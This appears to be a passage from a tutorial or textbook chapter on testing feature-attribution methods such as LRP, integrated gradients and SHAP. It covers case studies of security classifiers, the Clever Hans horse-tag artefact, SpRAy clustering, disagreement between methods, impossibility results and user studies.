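Random numbers would pass several of the following checks, so the checks can rule out an explanation but not confirm one.

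| Check | What failure looks like |
|---|---|
| Replace all weights with random ones and recompute | The signed relevances rank the features in almost the same order as before |
| Explain another class for the same input | The heatmap is almost the same after scaling, as with LRP rules that count only positive contributions |
| Multiply the input by random numbers | The result looks as convincing as the explanation, so the visible shapes may come from the input alone |
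| Train a copy on shuffled labels | The copy's signed relevances closely match those of the properly trained network |
| Run the method twice on the same input | The top features differ, so the method needs more samples or a fixed seed |
| Retrain from new random weights | The top features differ between equally accurate networks, so the explanation applies to one network and not to the task in general |

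## Working out which features drive a decision

An explanation of one decision shows which features mattered for one input. To learn what a classifier relies on in general, an analyst has to combine many explanations and test the pattern they suggest:

1. Explain many decisions with the same method, and count how often each feature ranks near the top for each class.
2. Look up how often the feature occurs in each class of the data.
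3. Form a hypothesis about why the classifier uses the feature.
4. Change the feature in real inputs, leave everything else alone, and see whether the output changes as the hypothesis predicts.

Counting is safer than averaging the relevances. A feature with a relevance of 1 for half of the inputs and −1 for the other half has an average relevance of 0, although it matters for every input.

### JavaScript and trailers in PDF files

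Warnecke and colleagues examined the explanations for their four security classifiers in this way. For the PDF classifier, Mimicus+, they collected the properties that integrated gradients ranked in the top five and compared how often each occurs in harmless and malicious files. The table gives seven of these properties. The last column is the malicious share divided by the harmless share.

| Property | Counts as evidence for | Harmless files | Malicious files | Ratio |
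|---|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript elements (count_javascript) | Malicious | 6.0% | 88.0% | 14.7 |
| JavaScript elements (count_js) | Malicious | 5.2% | 83.4% | 16.0 |
| Actions (count_action) | Malicious | 16.4% | 73.8% | 4.5 |
| Trailer sections (count_trailer) | Malicious | 89.3% | 97.7% | 1.09 |
| Average page position (pos_page_avg) | Malicious | 100.0% | 100.0% | 1.00 |
| Fonts (count_font) | Harmless | 98.4% | 20.8% | 0.21 |
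| Producer mismatch (producer_mismatch) | Harmless | 97.5% | 16.6% | 0.17 |

The JavaScript counts make sense because attackers often use JavaScript in malicious PDF files. The dataset has equal numbers of harmless and malicious files, so a rule that flagged every file with JavaScript would classify (88.0 + 94.0)/2 = 91.0% of them correctly. The network classifies 99.4% of the test files correctly, so it must also use other properties.

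Warnecke and colleagues warn that an attacker might evade the classifier by leaving out JavaScript or disguising it. Judging by their figures, this alone would often fail. About 12% of the malicious files contain no JavaScript, but the network misses only 0.2% of the malicious test files. If the test files resemble the rest, it catches at least 98% of the malicious files without JavaScript. An attacker who also imitated the fonts of a harmless file might do better, but confirming that would require an experiment with altered files.

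The trailer counts are harder to justify. Trailer sections are a normal part of PDF files and occur almost as often in harmless files as in malicious ones. Warnecke and colleagues consider these counts an artefact of the dataset, along with the number of boxes in US letter size.

The relevance of the page position is stranger, because every file has one, so it can't help to tell the classes apart. This relevance probably comes from the baseline. A network can use an input that is always 1 like a bias, and integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline then give that input relevance. Comparing frequencies reveals the problem, which no single explanation would.

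### Android apps and program code

A touchscreen, an entry in the launcher menu and permission to use the internet counted as evidence that an app was harmless in the Android classifier Drebin+, although all three are also common in malicious apps. Warnecke and colleagues conclude that the combination is an artefact that the network uses to recognise harmless apps.

A black-box method could easily have missed this. For one harmless app, the plain gradient highlighted these three features, while SHAP gave every feature a relevance of zero. SHAP deletes random features from copies of an app and learns from the copies whose classification changes, but deleting features from a harmless app rarely makes it look malicious. Warnecke and colleagues found that it is sometimes enough for as few as 5% of the altered copies to change class for the explanation to be usable, but only 31% of the harmless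 apps in the Drebin+ data reached that level.

The evidence for malicious apps was more convincing. It included permission to send text messages, permission to read the phone's status and a function that looks up the country of the SIM card. These fit known malware such as the FakeInstaller family, which secretly sends messages to premium-rate numbers.

In the code classifier, VulDeePecker, many semicolons, brackets and equality signs had high relevance. Warnecke and colleagues take this as a sign of overfitting, meaning that the network has learned peculiarities of its training examples. An analyst could test this by splitting one statement into two that together do the same thing, which adds punctuation but no flaw. If the score rises, the punctuation itself affects the classifier's decision.

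Other tokens in the code are easy to misread. In the snippet that copies 100 characters into space for 50, the tokens INT0 and INT1 have high relevance, which a reader could mistake for evidence that the network compares the two sizes. The system replaces numbers with such placeholders before the network receives the code, so the network has no access to the values 50 and 100. The system has also cut off most of the line that creates the smaller space.

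For DAMD, which reads an app's instructions, the explanations identified the malicious code itself. In every app of the GoldDream family, LRP and integrated gradients highlighted the same sequence of instructions. It belongs to a routine that intercepts incoming text messages and phone calls, stores the information in files and sends it to an external server. The highlighted sequences were also identical within two other malware families, DroidKungFu and DroidDream, and related to exploits and persistent installation.

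This is good evidence that the network uses code from the malicious part of these apps, but it may not recognise message interception in general. Apps in one family often share code, so the network may have learned to recognise a copied passage. If so, it could miss a routine that intercepts messages using different instructions.

### The horse classifier and the tag

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on *PASCAL VOC 2007*, a collection of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of objects. One was a neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small patterns in a picture and passes the summary to a linear classifier. The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to unintended signals from people.

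The network and the Fisher vector classifier performed about equally well on horses, with average precisions of 81.60% and 80.45%. LRP placed the network's relevance on the horse and rider, but concentrated the Fisher vector classifier's in the lower left corner, on a tag naming the source of the photograph. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, which nobody had noticed when the benchmark was established.

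Lapuschkin and colleagues then erased the tag from a horse picture. The Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier labelled it a horse. These changes show that the tag could decide whether the Fisher vector classifier labelled a picture a horse, which a heatmap alone could not establish.

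The classifier that relied on the tag was therefore not a neural network. Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest that the network ignored the tag because it had already learned what animals look like from training on the larger ImageNet collection. But *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) describes a VGG-16 network, trained on the PASCAL VOC 2007 data, for which the tag also had high relevance. The method was a version of LRP that calculates a range of plausible relevances for each pixel, and the tag stood out even at the low end of the range.

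### Names, logos and X-rays

Sundararajan and colleagues found a similar problem in a network that reads a question and predicts what type of answer it needs, such as a number, a date or yes/no. Integrated gradients mostly highlighted sensible phrases, such as "how many" for a number, and also revealed "total number" as another useful clue. But in "did charles oakley play more minutes than robert parish", "charles" counted as evidence for a yes/no answer.

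Two changes would test whether the name matters. If it does, replacing "charles" with a different first name should lower the score for yes/no, and adding "charles" to a question about a number should raise it. The word "did" at the start is a legitimate clue, so the predicted type may stay the same even if the score changes.

More recent networks have similar faults. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, studied networks that turn pictures into lists of numbers for other classifiers to use. They used BiLRP, which extends LRP to explain the similarity between two pictures by assigning relevance to pairs of features, one from each picture.

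PubMedCLIP, a medical network, treated two X-rays of COVID patients as similar because both had text printed on them. A COVID classifier that used its output had an accuracy of 88.6%, averaged over the two classes. This average did not show that the classifier was right about every image from one of the two sources but wrongly reported COVID in 40% of the healthy cases from the other.

CLIP, a general image network, treated pictures of garbage trucks as similar partly because of a logo in the corner. In a second experiment, Kauffmann and colleagues trained a classifier on CLIP's output to distinguish eight kinds of trucks, then inserted the logo into every picture so that it no longer indicated a garbage truck. Accuracy fell from 85.0% to 80.5%, so the logo mattered, but most of the correct answers did not depend on it.

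### Sorting heatmaps into groups

Looking through thousands of heatmaps takes a lot of time, and people miss patterns. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which computes an LRP heatmap for every picture of a class and groups similar heatmaps into clusters. A person then only has to work out what the heatmaps in each cluster have in common.

SpRAy found four clusters for the Fisher vector classifier's horse pictures. In one, the relevance was on the horse and rider, and in another, it was on wooden hurdles and other parts of a riding competition. In the remaining two, it was on the tag, with one cluster for upright pictures and one for wide ones.

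SpRAy also found an artefact in the neural network. The network only accepts square pictures, so the software fills in the missing borders. In pictures of aeroplanes, these borders are mostly plain blue sky, and the network had learned to use them as evidence for an aeroplane. Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed this when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand. Filling the borders differently strongly affected the network's output, which confirmed the finding.

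The method has limits when nearly all examples of a class share the artefact. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested it on small datasets of this kind, some artificial and some real. They grouped the pictures by class and by whether the artefact was present. In the horse example, the four groups would be horses with and without the tag, and other pictures with and without it.

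Most methods for correcting a network require each picture's group label. Delzer and Bender tested each of these methods with the true groups and with the groups SpRAy found. SpRAy struggled when the features were complex or one group was very small. This is a serious weakness, because the rare groups show what the classifier does when the artefact and the class no longer occur together.

Rare groups also made it hard to choose between corrected networks, because the validation data used to compare them contained too few pictures from these groups. Counterfactual knowledge distillation was the most consistently effective correction. It adds altered pictures to the training data to break the link between artefact and class, and doesn't require group labels.

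### When the methods disagree

Warnecke and colleagues measure how far two methods agree on a decision by the share of top features that their lists have in common:

IS = |T_i ∩ T_j| / k

Here T_i and T_j are the sets of the k features with the highest relevance under methods i and j. The result is 1 if the sets are identical and 0 if they share no features.

The overlap between two feature lists means little unless it is compared with chance. Two random lists of k features out of d share k/d of their entries on average. For lists of ten, this is 0.07 with the 135 PDF properties in Mimicus+ and 0.2 with the 50 code tokens in VulDeePecker. An overlap of 0.2 would therefore show some agreement for PDF files but none beyond chance for code.

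Warnecke and colleagues compared six methods and found considerable differences between them. On VulDeePecker, each method produced a different list of top ten features. LRP's lists can also differ between two networks with similar outputs. The researchers trained copies of Drebin+ and Mimicus+ on the original networks' predictions, as an outsider without access to the weights might do. LRP's top ten features for the copies and the originals overlapped by about 0.7 on Drebin+ and 0.55 on Mimicus+. Those values are far above chance, but an analyst who relied on a copy would still get several features wrong.

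In the spam example, the plain gradient and integrated gradients share only two of their top four features by absolute relevance, the link and the known sender. LRP gives only three features any relevance, so its fourth place depends on how the software breaks ties. Two methods can both be right despite a low overlap, so the next step is to compare the questions that the methods answer, each of which suggests an experiment.

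| Method | Features with the largest absolute relevances | Question | Matching experiment | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Signature, link, attachment, known sender | What would a small change affect? | Add a signature | 1 → −2 |
| LRP, ε near zero | Link, attachment, known sender | Which features fed the active neurons? | Delete the link | 1 → 0 |
| Integrated gradients, all-zero baseline | Known sender, link, both trigger words | What separates this email from an empty one? | Delete both trigger words | 1 → 0 |

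Only integrated gradients give the two trigger words any relevance, and deleting both words confirms that they matter. The deletion test must match the explanation it checks, because deleting only one word would have wrongly suggested that the explanation from integrated gradients was incorrect.

### What a list of relevances leaves out

The relevances of individual features don't show how the features work together. For the spam classifier, integrated gradients give the link 2/3 and the attachment 1/3. A classifier that added 2/3 for a link and 1/3 for an attachment would have the same relevances. Removing the attachment would lower that classifier's score by 1/3, but it lowers the spam classifier's score by 1, because the spam classifier gives the point only when both are present. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address such interactions or the logic of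 the network.

Relevances also don't show what role a feature plays. Suppose that another spam filter subtracts the number of links in an email's standard footer from the total number of links:

f = total links − footer links

An email with five links, three of them in the footer, has a score of 2. With a baseline of zero, all the methods except the plain gradient give the total number of links a relevance of 5 and the number of footer links a relevance of −3. The filter uses the footer links only to correct the total, so they may be equally common in spam and legitimate mail, though a reader might take the negative relevance to mean that they are typical of legitimate mail. An analyst who compared frequencies instead could wrongly conclude that the number of footer links is useless.

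Security software has to deal with a further problem, because attackers may deliberately manipulate explanations. Warnecke and colleagues describe attacks that look for a small change δ to the input x that minimises

distance(explanation of x + δ, chosen explanation) + γ · distance(f(x + δ), f(x))

The first term pulls the explanation towards one the attacker has chosen, and the second, weighted by γ, keeps the classifier's output almost the same. The attacker needs the network's weights, which is a practical obstacle. Yes/no features also make the attack harder, since they can only change by a whole step, and changing an app's instructions may break the app. Warnecke and colleagues nevertheless rate all six methods as weak in this respect.

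### Questions that relevances can't settle

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau and colleagues prove that some attribution methods can do no better than random guessing at certain questions about a model's behaviour. The proof has two conditions:

- The method is complete and linear. Integrated gradients and SHAP are both.
- The model comes from a moderately rich class of functions. Neural networks easily meet this condition.

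Someone working out which features drive a decision may want to know how the output responds to small changes in the input, whether the model relies on a spurious feature, or which change would reverse the decision.

Two functions with a single feature show how this can happen:

f(x) = x

g(x) = 4x − 6·ReLU(x − 1/2)

The functions f and g both equal 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at the input x = 1, so by completeness the relevance of x must be 1 in both cases. But if x rises to 1.1, f rises to 1.1 and g falls to 0.8. Anyone predicting the direction of change from the relevance alone must give the same answer for both functions, and will be wrong about one of them.

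The second condition matters because g has a bend between the baseline and the input. If the user knew that the model was a straight line, they could work out the slope from a relevance of 1, but a user who knows only that the model is a neural network cannot rule out a bend.

In practice, one can define the question precisely and then run the model on inputs chosen to answer it. Here, running it at x = 1 and x = 1.1 is enough. The plain gradient is not complete, but it also gives the right direction, with a value of 1 for f and −2 for g. In experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues, plain gradients sometimes did better than integrated gradients.

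The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for every network in the class, so a user can't infer from completeness and linearity alone that the relevances will answer a particular question. It does not prove that integrated gradients usually give wrong answers, and it is consistent with the removal tests on security classifiers, where integrated gradients found features that mattered to the output.

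*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) presents a different impossibility result, in which scores for single features fail even for very simple functions with only one group of correlated features. It proposes scoring groups of features together instead. For the spam classifier, this would mean one score for the two trigger words and another for the link and the attachment. A person or a training procedure still has to find the right groups.

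### Whether explanations help people judge a model

A relevance score can be correct and still not help the person who reads it. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) tested this by asking 64 people online to predict whether a VGG-16 network would recognise a cat or a horse in each of 14 new pictures. For each prediction, the participants could study 12 similar pictures and the network's results for them, including correct detections, missed animals and false alarms. Half also had LRP heatmaps for these 12 pictures.

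Participants with heatmaps predicted 60.7% of the results correctly (about 8.5 of 14 pictures), compared with 55.1% (about 7.7) for those without. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045), and both groups did little better than the 50% expected from guessing between two answers.

The heatmaps helped people notice some of the features they highlighted. Alqaraawi and colleagues could not tell whether this made people less likely to notice other features, such as an overall property of the picture that a heatmap does not usually show. The study covered one network, two kinds of animals and the αβ rule with α = 2 and β = 1, so other LRP rules or a different task might give a different result. The researchers chose LRP over LIME partly because most people in their pilot studies preferred its outlines, which is not evidence of accuracy.

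Explanations can also increase trust without good reason. Alqaraawi and colleagues cite an experiment by Lai and Tan in which people tried to identify fake reviews with a classifier's help. Highlighting words made people trust the classifier's predictions more, even when the words were chosen at random. A user's confidence in an explained decision is therefore a poor measure of whether the explanation is right.

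A study from July 2026 compares explanations with human judgements in a different way. Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2026), in *A Human-Centered Validation of the Explainability-Performance Coefficient*, did not ask people to judge a model. They tested whether a new score for explanations agrees with existing human annotations. The score combines two removal tests:

EPC = (k/100) · (P_bottom − P_top) / P

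P is the model's original performance, P_bottom is its performance without the lowest-ranked k% of features, and P_top is its performance without only the remaining, highest-ranked features. Suppose a model has an accuracy of 0.90, which falls to 0.85 without the bottom 80% of features and to 0.35 without the top 20%. The result is 0.8 × (0.85 − 0.35)/0.90, or 0.44. The value is large only when the model depends heavily on a small set of features.

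Oliva and Lago-Fernández compared the scores with a list of words people had rated as positive or negative and with regions people had marked in ImageNet pictures. Methods with higher scores agreed better with both. Integrated gradients did best overall, although results depended on the type of data and network.

An explanation's agreement with human annotations is useful evidence of its accuracy only if the model uses the same features as people. An accurate explanation of the Fisher vector classifier would highlight the tag in the corner of the photograph, while a person would mark the horse. A test based on human annotations would give that explanation a low score, even though it led Lapuschkin and colleagues to discover that the classifier relied on the tag.
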